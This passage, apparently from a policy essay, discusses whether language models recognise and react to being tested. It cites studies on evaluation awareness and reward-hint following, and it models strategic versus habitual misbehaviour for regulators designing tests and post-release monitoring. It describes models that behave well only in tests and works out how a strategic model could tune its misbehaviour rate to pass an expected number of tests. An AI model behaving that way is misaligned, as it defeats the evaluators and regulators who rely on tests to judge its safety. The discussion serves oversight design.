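Much of this conduct could come from trained habits rather than strategy. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models, most of them fairly small. The best scored 0.714 at recognising tests, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied the format of a prompt separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. Some models that had seemed to recognise tests did little better than chance, because they had mostly learned what a test usually looks like.

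Nayan and colleagues also added a sentence to harmful requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess their response reduced compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. A model that was hiding its behaviour from testers should have become more careful only when it expected a grader. Larger frontier models may behave differently.

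*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also questions the idea that models are trying to find out whether they are being tested. The researchers started with that explanation, but whether the model was being tested did not seem to matter much to it. As training for ability continued, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward rather than direct instructions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, nevertheless say that test awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, quotes them as accepting that reasoning about how one will be scored "does not in itself cause harm".

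Some decisions don't depend on whether a model reasons about being tested. Suppose that out of 100 versions of a model, nine behave well everywhere, one behaves well only in tests, and 90 fail the tests. If the developer releases one of the passing versions at random, there is a one in ten chance that it behaves well only in tests. That risk gives the regulator a reason to want realistic tests and monitoring after release, whether or not any version reasoned about the tests.

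The distinction does matter when the regulator decides how many tests to run. A model that misbehaves at a fixed rate of 10% has only a 0.003% chance of passing 99 tests. A strategic model that expects 99 tests lowers its rate to 1% and has a 37% chance of passing. Keeping the number of tests secret wouldn't affect the fixed-rate model, but it would help against the strategic one. If the strategic model planned for nine tests and faced 99, it would misbehave 10% of the time and have the same 0.003% chance of passing.

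The reason a model responds to the test also affects how to repair it when it fails. If the fault is a habit tied to a certain format, the developer can train the model on ordinary-looking examples and the regulator can test it again in several formats. If the model is strategic, training it on the failed tests may teach it to recognize tests, so the regulator would need to keep some tests that the developer has never seen.

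The limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend also depends on this distinction. A habit that causes harm at random will probably show up among the first few hundred thousand users, but a strategic model that can recognise a trial may behave well until full release. The regulator would therefore also have to limit what the model can do after approval.
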